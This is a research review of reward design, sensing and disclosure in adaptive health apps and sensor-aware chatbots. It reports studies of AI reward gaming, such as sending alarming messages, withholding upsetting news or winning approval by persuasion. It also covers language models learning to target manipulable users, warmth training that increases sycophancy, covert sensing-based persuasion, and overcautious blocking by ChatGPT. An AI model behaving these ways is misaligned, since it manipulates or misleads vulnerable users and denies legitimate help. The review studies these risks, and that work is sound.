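The cost is there because a basic bandit considers only the next reward. The developers assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing worse, so an algorithm without a cost would have little reason to hold back. An algorithm that modeled how each prompt changes a person's future responses could take habituation into account, but it would need more data than the trial could supply. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, instead proposed a simple charge, with these planned values:

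| Average brushing quality over the past week | Share of recent decision points with a prompt | Cost of sending another |
|---|---|---|
| Above 111 seconds | Half or less | 0 |
| Above 111 seconds | More than 50%, up to 80% | 100 |
| Above 111 seconds | More than 80% | 200 |
| 111 seconds or less | 80% or less | 0 |
| 111 seconds or less | More than 80% | 100 |

Both averages give more weight to recent events, so a prompt from a week ago counts about 38 percent as much as the latest one. With a penalty of 100, a prompt would have to add 100 seconds of good brushing to be worth sending, which is most of the two minutes that dentists recommend. The penalty applies sooner to people who already brush well because the developers expected them to lose patience sooner.

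The team tested the penalty for prompting in simulations in which over-prompted people became less responsive. In every version, the algorithm without the penalty produced the worst brushing quality. But the simulated people became less responsive at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalty, and the data behind the simulation came from 13 people who had received no prompts. The simulations show only that the penalty works if people tire of prompts in the way the team assumed.

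The second version of HeartSteps, the walking app, estimated this cost from data. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe a running measure of how many suggestions a person has had, called the *dosage*. The algorithm updates it at each of the day's five decision points:

> New dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision point

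A suggestion's weight in the dosage halves in just under three days. The algorithm favors a new suggestion only if the predicted gain in steps exceeds the predicted loss of later steps at the current dosage, and it re-estimates that loss every night.

Repetition causes a related problem for systems that choose among exercises. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* reports that earlier bandit algorithms tended to settle on the same few exercises, which became less effective with repetition. Its algorithm therefore treats an exercise's expected benefit as depending on how long ago the person last did it or how many times in a row they have done it.

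### What Oralytics learned

After the trial, Trella and colleagues checked whether what the algorithm appeared to have learned could be due to chance. For each of 16 states, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts made no difference in that state, then compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial. In some states, the real estimates stood out from the simulated ones. Prompts seemed to help in the evening when people had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They seemed not to help in the morning when people were brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app.

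In a third state, mornings after a week of poor brushing and frequent prompts, the estimated benefit of prompting rose steadily during the trial. But it rose about as much in the simulations where prompts had no effect in that state, so the rise was probably due to chance, which a developer could not have known from the trial estimates alone.

The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether the algorithm improved brushing more than a fixed schedule would have. The algorithm also couldn't correct badly timed prompts, because the system timed them throughout the trial by the usual brushing times participants gave at the start. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* that in 47.6 percent of the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived.

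The follow-up trial sends each prompt with a fixed probability of one half and adapts only the timing. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59 percent of the adapted times fell within the three hours before a brushing, compared with 49 percent of the times people had specified. The advantage was not statistically significant for windows of two hours or less, and these early results don't show whether people brush better. In the older data, adaptive timing did little for people with irregular routines.

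### When silence is better

A designer can work out when a prompt is worth sending with a simple calculation. Suppose a prompt produces a gain of 0.2 if the person needs it and a cost of 0.1 if they don't. It pays on average only if:

> Chance of need > cost ÷ (gain + cost) = 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = one third

The stress detector whose flags were right 31 percent of the time falls just short. The table compares it with other rules over 100 moments, including 10 when the person needs help. The last column also includes a penalty of 0.02 for every prompt, needed or not, because each one interrupts the person.

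| When the system sends a prompt | Prompts | Prompts the person needed | Net benefit before burden | Net benefit after burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At every moment | 100 | 10 | −7.0 | −9.0 |
| When flagged (specificity 80%) | 26 | 8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| When flagged (specificity 95%) | 12.5 | 8 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Whenever needed, with no errors | 10 | 10 | +2.0 | +1.8 |

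With the original detector, a system that never acts does better than one that acts on every flag. Ignoring burden, acting on every flag would break even if specificity rose from 80 to just over 82 percent. Including burden raises the chance of need required to justify acting from 33 to 40 percent, and specificity would then have to reach about 87 percent. These gains and losses are invented, but trials can estimate real ones. In the intern trial, for example, messages slightly lowered mood on average.

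With the original detector, the chance of need is 31 percent after a flag and about 3 percent without one. Sensor data can therefore improve the decision only when the required chance is between those two values. If it is higher, the system should always stay silent, and if it is lower, the system should always speak. Suppose that stopping a resignation the woman would regret counts as a benefit of 5 on the same scale, and an unnecessary question still counts as a harm of 0.1. The required chance then falls to about 2 percent, so the assistant should ask about every such letter without using data from the ring.

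### Need and receptivity

People who need help aren't always receptive to it, so *PULSE* (2026), a study of passive sensing in cancer survivors, separately predicts whether people want help with their emotions and whether they are available for it.

A prompt is harder to justify when some of the people who need help can't take it in. With a specificity of 95 percent, 64 percent of flagged people need help. If only half of them can take it in, and a prompt to any other flagged person does a harm of 0.1, the chance of a gain is 32 percent, again just below the threshold of one third.

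People may be least receptive to help when they need it most. This seemed true of office workers, who were less likely to start an exercise on days with more meetings. The parents in the study of stress exercises, by contrast, were most receptive between activities, such as before the bedtime routine, and earlier research had identified such transitions as especially stressful. But only 29 parents took part, so designers shouldn't assume that other people will also be receptive at stressful times.

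A system can find receptive moments by asking users. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) proposes having them describe their routines and when they expect to be reachable. Of the five mental health systems covered by *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, only one accounted for receptivity, using a daily questionnaire about when people expected to be receptive. These forecasts still need to be checked against behavior, since Oralytics participants often brushed their teeth well before or after the times they had given.

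Other systems learn from each user's responses. The protocol *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Promote Walking Behavior and Reduce Stationary Time* sets aside two weeks to learn in which situations each person responds best to three kinds of notification. For a new user with no such record, *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* recommends starting with a reasonable fixed time or a random choice among several times.

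### Five rewards and their loopholes

An algorithm can score well on any of the usual rewards without helping:

| Reward | A way to score well without helping |
|---|---|
| Taps and time in the app | Send alarming messages that people feel they have to open |
| Receptivity, measured by replies | Send prompts only when people would answer anyway |
| A sensor's stress score | Discourage exciting activities, or act just before the score would fall by itself |
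| Reported mood | Leave out true but upsetting news |
| Goals the person endorses later | Persuade the person to approve of whatever happened |

Taps and replies are convenient to optimize because they are plentiful and arrive quickly. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes MiWaves, an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis, which used engagement with the app and its prompts as its reward. Engagement is a reasonable first target, since advice that nobody reads can't help, but an algorithm could raise it while cannabis use stayed the same. The notifications planned for the chronic pain version of Wysa are also meant to increase engagement, and one rule would send more of them when a user's mental health symptoms have worsened. If taps were the only measure, that rule would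 look successful whenever worried people opened more messages, even if they felt no better.

An assistant can track sensor scores without asking users to reply, but a score can improve when the person's life does not. Garmin's stress score tends to be higher when people are happy and excited, so an assistant could lower it by persuading someone not to go to a party. In the heart rate variability trials, a sensor measure could improve more after well-timed prompts without any matching advantage in how people felt.

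Reported mood is closer to what people care about. However, if the woman with the ring rates her mood every evening, an assistant rewarded for high ratings does better by not telling her that resigning this month would cost her a bonus. Rewarding improvement creates a different problem. The study of parents compared stress just before an exercise with stress ten minutes after it. An algorithm rewarded for a drop between the two could learn to wait until stress peaks, because stress usually falls from a peak without help. Comparing that drop with the drop at moments randomly assigned to have no prompt would remove most of this advantage, but would require more survey questions.

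A designer could instead ask people months later whether the assistant had served their goals. Their answers would be the closest measure of the distal, or long-term, outcome, but the algorithm would get only one answer per person after hundreds of decisions. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) notes that learning methods commonly use rewards based on short-term outcomes, and proposes a way to directly estimate the best rule for a long-term outcome.

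As a compromise, the upcoming version of HeartSteps will aim to improve how people feel about physical activity instead of their step count in the next half hour, according to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites evidence that these feelings better predict whether people stay active. A system can measure them far sooner than long-term health, but they are self-reported and share the weaknesses of reported mood.

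### When the system changes the person who judges it

A deeper problem with later approval is that the assistant has months to influence it. Suppose the assistant persuades the woman to wait, then keeps mentioning her pension and her friendly colleagues. By June she is glad she stayed, so the assistant succeeded by her current standards, though it failed by the ones she held on the morning of the letter. Her June rating would be the same whether better information or steady pressure changed her mind.

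Carroll and colleagues analyze this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, an AI system's actions can change what a person values, so the person can score the same event differently before and after the change. They compare eight definitions of what it means to serve such a person. Every definition either can permit undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical. A designer therefore has to decide which of a person's changing judgments should count, and more data won't settle that question.

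Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. An average satisfaction score would hide the manipulation. An assistant that also had sleep and stress data could have more signs of who is susceptible, and when.

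Mobile health algorithms have had less scope for this kind of influence. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) notes that recently deployed bandits treat a person's context as something the system doesn't affect, and adjust their rewards to compensate. This assumption is a flaw when people get tired of prompts, but it also means that these algorithms don't plan to change someone now for a higher reward later. In Oralytics, the adjustment for future effects can only count against sending a prompt, and the algorithm can't write its own messages. An assistant that chooses its own words and is trained for long-term satisfaction would have neither restriction.

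### Limits, agreed goals and simulation

Designers have a good reply to these objections because they can limit how a system pursues its reward. They can cap what it does, agree on goals with users in advance and test the design on simulated people first.

Hard limits are the most dependable of these measures because they hold even if the reward is wrong. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) describes an AI agent that reviews 30 days of a person's data and writes its own sleep reminders. It can send at most three a day and saves a record of each decision for a human to review. The first runs, with one person's data, showed that the system works technically but not that it improves sleep. Capping the number of reminders also doesn't prevent manipulative ones, so an assistant needs limits on what it says and on delaying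 the user's instructions.

Agreeing on goals in advance gives the system a standard that it can't change. In January, the woman could tell the assistant always to question a resignation, or never to. She must be able to revise that goal, because people change their minds for good reasons. The assistant should not be rewarded for persuading her to revise it, and it could ask about her goals at set times rather than on mornings when it is seeking approval for a particular answer.

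Researchers can use simulation to catch bad designs before anyone uses them. Gazi and colleagues call their simulated populations *JITAI-Twins*. Researchers build one from earlier data, test several algorithms on it, run the best in a real trial and use the results to improve the simulation. They also vary the assumptions they can't check. Gazi and colleagues advise keeping data from people who lost interest, since real users will lose interest too.

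The method is weakest for the parts of the system that are new. No earlier HeartSteps trial measured feelings about physical activity, so the team has to infer them from how much people moved with and without prompts. A simulation built this way can show how an algorithm performs if the inference is right, but it can't show that a suggestion makes people resent exercise unless the team has included that possibility.

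In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a more advanced twin from the step counts of 1,507 people who had received no suggestions, then adjusted it using earlier HeartSteps trials. The twin reproduced the daily activity patterns of a later trial better than simpler simulators did. But on two measures of how activity varied over time, the simulated people differed from one another only about 30 percent as much as real people did. Tests on a twin with too little variety could easily miss a reward that harms a small minority, which is the danger in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

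After further training on that later trial, the twin's estimate of the effect of suggestions was −0.02 percent of weekly steps, or practically zero. The researchers attribute this to HeartSteps and not to the twin, though they can't guarantee that the twin captures true causal effects. An effect near zero is plausible because people received only about 2.7 suggestions a week. At the 35 extra steps per suggestion found in the first HeartSteps trial, that would add only 0.2 percent for someone who walks 50,000 steps a week. The researchers have not yet tested design choices based on this twin in a live trial.

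Monitoring a running system can catch some problems that simulation missed. Trella and colleagues label problems red if they harm participants' experience or the usefulness of the data, yellow if they stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green if staff must document them for later analysis. They also prepare automatic fallbacks, such as sending prompts with a probability of one half if the algorithm crashes. These precautions were worthwhile, because some Oralytics participants received blank schedules early in the trial and a MiWaves participant received the decision meant for someone else.

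Their definition of a learning failure covers technical faults such as corrupted data, but they deliberately left out errors of logic. A system that had no technical faults but optimized a bad reward could run for months without triggering an alert, provided it didn't send an unreasonable number of prompts. To catch that, developers would have to track an outcome that the algorithm never optimizes, such as cannabis use for MiWaves or, for the assistant, whether people later regret the decisions it encouraged or delayed. Developers should examine the worst-affected users as well as the average.

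## What changes when a chatbot adapts to the user's body or mood?

Bodily data changes what a chatbot talks about, and people find its replies more personal. So far, studies don't show that using this data makes people less stressed. Most systems in earlier trials chose when to send a short message or exercise. A chatbot writes each reply itself, so a user's poor night of sleep can affect all of its advice and how gently it words that advice. A chatbot can also infer distress from the user's words, as ChatGPT already does on a large scale.

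### A memory built from a ring

*MEM-STRESS* tested a stress-support chatbot that reads data from an Oura ring. The ring supplies about 160 measurements a day, too many for a language model to handle well, so the system condenses them in three layers:

1. *Episodic memory* is the complete record. The chatbot never reads it directly.
2. *Pattern memory* compares the day before each conversation with the person's average over all earlier days of the study. It describes each change in a plain sentence, and labels changes below 5 percent as stable.
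3. *Semantic memory* is a cautious interpretation of those changes, which a language model writes using a summary of past conversations.

The chatbot receives the second and third layers. It also gets a list of up to eight changes that seem relevant to what the user just wrote, each with a hint about how to respond.

The 5 percent threshold is low, at 21 minutes for someone who averages seven hours of sleep. If that person's sleep has a standard deviation of 45 minutes, nearly two nights in three would count as a change. The average is also unreliable at first, because it covers at most three days when the conversations begin.

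The chatbot is instructed to base every response primarily on the ring's data and to open each conversation by summarizing them. It is also instructed to trust the user's experience over the data when the two conflict, but the user has to notice the conflict and speak up for that to happen.

### What the ring data changed

The study lasted four weeks and included 60 adults from a university community. Half used the chatbot with ring data, and half used one that remembered only past conversations. Every other day, participants wrote about a recent stressful event and then talked with their chatbot. Both chatbots suggested exercises from dialectical behavior therapy, which teaches skills for tolerating distress and managing emotions.

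| Outcome | With ring data | Without ring data | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived stress (0–40), start to end | 23.9 to 20.5 (−14.2%) | 22.4 to 21.6 (−3.6%) | No |
| Praised tailored replies | 44.4% | 14.3% | Yes |
| Agreed that the chatbot understood their situation | 62.1% | 39.3% | No |
| Said they now reflected differently on stress or emotions | 69.0% | 46.4% | No |
| Found suggestions generic or repetitive | 63.0% | 57.1% | No |

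In the researchers' main model, stress fell by 2.3 points more in the ring group over 12 conversations. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less, so the ring data may have helped noticeably or not at all. The study could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger. The ring group also started with slightly higher stress, so its scores may have had further to fall back toward average. Mood improved by similar amounts during conversations with both chatbots.

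Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret because the researchers didn't assign people at random. Volunteers responded to one of two flyers, only one of which advertised the chance to try a smart ring. Ring availability and quotas also affected who joined which group. Only one group wore rings, so any benefit could have come from wearing one and looking at its app.

The chatbots also differed in ways unrelated to the ring. The one with ring data wrote a new opening message each time, could give longer replies and had a longer summary of past conversations. The other opened with a template that repeated the user's words. Some of the praise for tailored replies may therefore have been a reaction to the better opening. A fairer trial would give everyone a ring and the same style of opening, then randomize whose chatbot could see the data.

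The ring data seem to have shifted the advice toward physical techniques. The chatbot with ring data mentioned TIPP, a set of body-calming techniques including cold water and paced breathing, in 14.5 percent of conversations, compared with 5.7 percent for the other chatbot. It mentioned problem solving about half as often (5.9 against 11.7 percent) and rarely mentioned cost-benefit analysis (1.3 against 7.0 percent). This is partly by design, because the specific hints in its list all concern calming down, resting or moving. If the woman with the ring told such a chatbot that her job was unbearable, it might be more likely to help her calm down and less likely to help her decide whether to leave.

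### When the data misled

In the ring group, 48 percent reported sensor or tracking problems, such as runs recorded as swimming. One participant said the chatbot had called their sleep bad after nights when they had slept well and the ring had given a high score. Comparing sleep with a personal average could cause this kind of mistake, because a good night looks like a decline if the person usually sleeps even better.

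The chatbot could also misinterpret accurate data. One participant was blaming themselves for a few unproductive days. Their sensor data showed more activity and less recovery than usual, and the chatbot replied that signs of stress in the body explained why their mindset felt "more fragile". The participant explained that they had spent their energy traveling with their partner. The researchers closely read 15 of this chatbot's conversations and found that the data supported every statement it made about the body. Checking a chatbot's statements against the sensor record would therefore miss this kind of error.

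In some conversations, the chatbot brought up bodily data even though the user had reported little stress, which could make ordinary variation seem like a problem. The researchers recommend that a chatbot ask about a change instead of telling the user what it means, and that it flag missing or implausible readings. They also want users to be able to see and delete the chatbot's memory, and developers to collect only the data they use. Their own chatbot never mentioned temperature, although the ring supplied it.

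The researchers warn that a memory of bodily data may make a chatbot seem more authoritative than it is. They excluded people who reported a mental health diagnosis or substantial distress and monitored conversations throughout for signs of danger. Their results may not apply to more vulnerable users or to a product without such monitoring.

### Two chatbots with the same ring

*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) compared HealthGuru, a sleep-coaching chatbot, with another chatbot that also had access to data from the user's Oura ring. Sixteen people used each chatbot for 20 days, with the order varied between participants. Both chatbots answered questions about the ring data, but HealthGuru also used techniques from behavior-change research and suggested activities suited to the weather and location, such as a jog in a nearby park on a sunny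 afternoon.

People slept an average of 22 minutes longer with HealthGuru than with the other chatbot (6.84 hours against 6.48), and their activity scores were higher. HealthGuru's activity recommender used sleep quality as its reward, but the ring's sleep score didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots (78 against 75), and neither did sleep efficiency, heart rate variability or readiness. The paper reports identical test statistics for sleep duration and activity, so one of those results may be a copying error. If the extra sleep is real, it came from HealthGuru's coaching and suggestions, because both chatbots had the ring data.

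Participants followed a median of 48 percent of HealthGuru's recommendations, compared with 37 percent of the other chatbot's. One said, "I find myself following the chatbot's advice more often than not." A coach is meant to get people to follow advice, but this also makes bad advice more harmful. Another participant described being told to take a walk because it was sunny, when they felt dehydrated and wanted to rest.

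HealthGuru also influenced how people explained their tiredness. One user had worried about not sleeping enough until the chatbot said the sleep score was fine and low activity was more likely the cause. This may have spared the user needless worry. But a ring can't establish why someone is tired, and one of three experts who reviewed the chatbot's replies found some conclusions unconvincing because they rested on a single data point.

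### Most flagged moments need no conversation

Both of these chatbots waited for the user to start a session. A watch could instead start the conversation when it detects stress. *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) describes how two doctoral students tried something close to this on themselves for 22 days. When a smartwatch detected a bodily change associated with stress, it prompted the student to describe what was happening. The student could then discuss the event with a chatbot.

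The two participants logged 98 events and wanted the chatbot's help with 22 of them. They wanted help with fewer than half of the 43 negative events. They didn't want to chat about "Rushing to catch a flight" or "Feeling hungry". They wanted help with coding problems on some occasions but not others, so knowing the cause of the stress wasn't enough to predict whether they would welcome help.

Timing may also have affected how often the two students wanted help. One used the chatbot soon after each event and discussed 16 of 48 events with it. The other waited until the end of the day and discussed only 6 of 50, perhaps because many problems had passed by then. The students rated 13 of these 22 conversations good or very good. If the chatbot had started a conversation after all 98 events, about 13 would therefore have been good and about 85 unwanted or disappointing.

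A few words from the user can add a lot to a pulse reading, as two people found with chatbots they had designed themselves. When one student mentioned trouble replicating a paper, a structured debugging plan helped more than muscle relaxation. Repeated advice to take a deep breath was frustrating, and a pulse reading alone would support only that kind of generic advice. Two people's experience can't show how often others would want help.

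Some of the same researchers then built EmBot, an app that opens a conversation after a watch detects stress. The user can first confirm or reject the detection, or add context. *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (Dongre, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) reports feedback from 15 clinicians and researchers who were shown the app with simulated stress events. Several wanted the chatbot to explain why it had started the conversation, for example by mentioning a raised heart rate. They also suggested limiting alerts, detecting when a user has lost interest, and asking short questions before offering advice.

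The experts thought it would be difficult to decide how confident the chatbot should sound. If it is too definite, it misrepresents ambiguous data, and if it is too cautious, it is of little use. They also worried that people would give a chatbot more authority when a sensor had triggered it. The experts were responding to a demonstration, so their opinions, though informed, can't show how people would react to the app during a stressful week.

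### A literature that mostly reads text

Few researchers have studied chatbots that use bodily data. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 papers about tools that help people track, understand or manage their emotions. Of these tools, 27 used only text and three used physiological signals. Twenty-seven of the studies had 25 or fewer participants, and the participants were mostly young adults and people from university communities.

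Of the three tools with physiological signals, two converted brain or heart signals into emotion labels, and the third summarized heart rate in words. None gave the language model the raw data. Liu and colleagues warn that such conversions lose detail and pass on errors. If the software wrongly labels someone as anxious, the chatbot may base the whole conversation on that mistake.

They recommend models that process the signals directly. This would preserve detail, but excitement and distress could still produce similar signals. Mistakes could also be harder to find, because a user can read and correct the sentence "your sleep fell by 20 percent" but can't inspect a model's internal representation of a pulse.

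Liu and colleagues make the more practical criticism that text-based tools require people to type and read a lot when distress may have left them little energy for either. Sensors could reduce that effort, but the experience of the two students suggests that it would still be worth asking the user for a few words.

### When ChatGPT detects distress in text

OpenAI has documented several ways ChatGPT responds to signs of distress in users' messages. These signs can affect which model answers, what the reply says, or who is told about the conversation.

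The change of model caused the most controversy. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on September 2, 2025, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which takes more time before answering. It said the switch would happen whichever model the user had selected, because its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

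By late September, the description had broadened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. Many emotional conversations involve no acute distress, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an outside test in which harmless personal messages often triggered the switch.

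Users objected both to the switching and to the lack of notice. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose their own model. A user who posted *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* on OpenAI's forum saw a label on the switched replies, but said the switch changed the tone of emotional and creative conversations. In another thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a user claimed that OpenAI was switching ordinary messages to save money. Forum posts can't establish OpenAI's motive, but such suspicions are hard to dispel when the switching is secret.

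Some of the complaints came from people the system was presumably meant to help. The Decoder reported that neurodivergent users and people under stress had relied on ChatGPT to organize their thoughts and manage daily life. They now encountered more blocked content and overly cautious reactions to neutral statements, and ChatGPT lost track of conversations more often.

Acute distress is much rarer than everyday stress, so false alarms are an even bigger problem for a distress detector than for a stress detector. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involves acute distress, a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would raise about 11 false alarms for every correct flag. That error rate may be acceptable if a false alarm only means a slower answer of the same quality. It is harder to defend if the replacement model is colder or refuses more, because most of the people affected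 would not be in danger.

OpenAI also retrained its default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts and deployed the update on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its desired behavior. This figure measures how well the model follows OpenAI's policy and doesn't show whether users fared better.

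Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to use warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In OpenAI's tests where signs of risk were spread across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others.

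Those figures are hard to judge without the starting rates. An improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes, and a mistaken note could affect later conversations. OpenAI didn't publish a false-alarm rate. It found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

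The most consequential response is to contact another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then assess the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. The notification says that self-harm came up in a concerning way but includes no details of the chat.

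This arrangement avoids the main objections to switching models, because the user chooses it in advance and hears about it before anyone acts. But it protects only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that setup may be difficult for someone in crisis, and estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. Human review could also cause delays. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reads disturbing messages and can't keep up, though it may not be the group that reviews these notifications.

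It is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models the way Turley described. Neither of the May 2026 announcements mentions the switching. OpenAI's release notes for late September through October 2026 record GPT-6's arrival in ordinary chats in October, but don't mention how ChatGPT routes sensitive conversations.

### Does a warmer reply cost accuracy?

A system that detects sadness or stress will often respond more warmly, with good reason. The two students found practical advice incomplete without emotional support, though sympathy alone didn't solve their problems. Some of the experts who tried EmBot wanted its tone to depend on what the watch had detected. But a chatbot can sound sympathetic without understanding the user. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people rated language models' supportive replies as more empathic than those of humans, and other research in which the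 models had a much poorer grasp of what users were going through.

A chatbot that tries to be warm can also end up agreeing with a user's mistakes. Suppose the woman with the ring writes that she feels awful and must resign today or lose her unused vacation pay. If she is wrong about the pay, a useful reply would correct her, however gently, but the kindest-sounding reply may be to sympathize and help her resign quickly.

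Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this danger in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They trained five language models to give warmer replies, then compared them with the originals on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. They still scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a developer relying on those benchmarks could have missed the problem.

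The experiment changed the models through training, so it doesn't show that a model will make more mistakes if it merely learns that a user slept badly, or if a developer tells it to be gentle for one conversation. *MEM-STRESS* can't settle this because its two chatbots were both told to sound like a calm, emotionally intelligent friend. OpenAI's finding that users had no preference between replies with and without safety summaries doesn't settle it either, because people may like a reply that wrongly agrees with them.

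Developers could test an assistant by asking it the same questions with and without a record of a short night's sleep, and with and without an instruction to be gentle. Some of the questions should contain a false belief, such as the one about vacation pay. If accuracy fell only with the instruction, developers would need to change how the assistant expresses warmth. If accuracy fell with the sleep record alone, the assistant would be giving tired people worse answers even without an instruction to treat them differently.

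## Should the assistant tell people what it has inferred?

An assistant should tell people when bodily data may be affecting its replies, but it should be much more cautious about telling them how they feel. Hidden adaptation may make a chatbot more persuasive, and people can't object to it if they don't know about it. But telling someone they slept badly may make them feel more tired, even if the device was wrong.

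### Arguing with a chatbot that reads the body

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot in virtual reality. The headset contained a heart rate sensor and cameras that measured the wearer's pupils. Everyone wore it throughout, so they couldn't tell from the equipment whether the chatbot was receiving the readings.

Each participant chose four statements they had a clear view on, about subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living. The chatbot, built on GPT-4 Turbo, argued the opposite side of each for six to eight minutes. In half the conversations, it received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. It was also told to infer the person's state, choose a tone to match, and never mention the signals. Participants had one conversation with sensing and one without. The experimenter then told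 them the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupils, and they had one more of each kind.

Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when sensing was on (3.75 against 2.33 on a seven-point scale). Across the whole study, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. Opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further with sensing on a seven-point scale, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.07.

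After the announcement, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. The researchers found no clear sign that the effect on opinions also shrank, but this is weak evidence that the effect lasted, because a study with so few conversations could easily have missed a decline. Knowing about the sensing didn't help people spot it. One participant said that "during the chat, I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

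### Was it the data or the instructions?

The announcement always came halfway through, so people may have rated the later conversations differently for other reasons. Ratings dropped sharply at that point rather than gradually, which makes fatigue a less likely explanation but doesn't prove that the announcement caused the drop.

A more serious problem is that turning sensing on gave the chatbot both the data and instructions to infer a state and adapt its tone. Either could have made it more persuasive. With sensing on, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent with sensing off. If people found the chatbot convincing because it asked fewer questions and asserted more, a developer could get the same result without a sensor.

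Wei and colleagues did separate the two in a preliminary test, but only to see whether the replies changed, not whether they persuaded anyone. Four researchers judged replies without knowing how the chatbot had produced them:

| What the chatbot received | Judgments that the reply adapted to emotion |
|---|---|
| Data and instructions | 251 of 252 (99.6%) |
| Instructions only | 38 of 252 (15.1%) |
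| Data only | 7 of 252 (2.8%) |
| Neither | 18 of 252 (7.1%) |

Data without instructions made no visible difference, but a sleep record might still change an assistant's tone. A model may ignore a figure for pulse variation and still react to the sentence "slept four hours", which is far easier to interpret. Newer models may also behave differently from GPT-4 Turbo.

Researchers could test what the body's signals contribute by giving the chatbot the same instructions in every conversation but sometimes supplying signals recorded from someone else. If it persuaded people equally well with the wrong person's signals, its persuasiveness would come from the instructions. The result matters less for disclosure than it seems, because in either case people talked to a chatbot with instructions to adjust its tone to them, and many changed their minds without knowing about those instructions.

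### False reports about sleep

Telling people what an assistant has inferred about their state can change that state, which complicates disclosure as a remedy for hidden inferences. To show this, researchers have to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the night's sleep, so they give people false reports about how they slept.

Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, gave 22 people with insomnia a motion-sensing watch and a bedside display. On each of three mornings, the display showed a sleep quality score of either 1 ("poor") or 4 ("good"). Participants believed the score was calculated from the watch's data, but the researchers had fixed it in advance.

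The watch recorded about as much sleep before bad scores (7.2 hours) as before good ones (7.3 hours). But on days with a bad score, people reported more sleepiness and more negative thoughts, and they checked their bodies more for signs of tiredness. They also did more to cope with the supposed bad night, such as napping or canceling plans. An assistant that could see those naps and canceled plans might treat them as confirmation of its own message.

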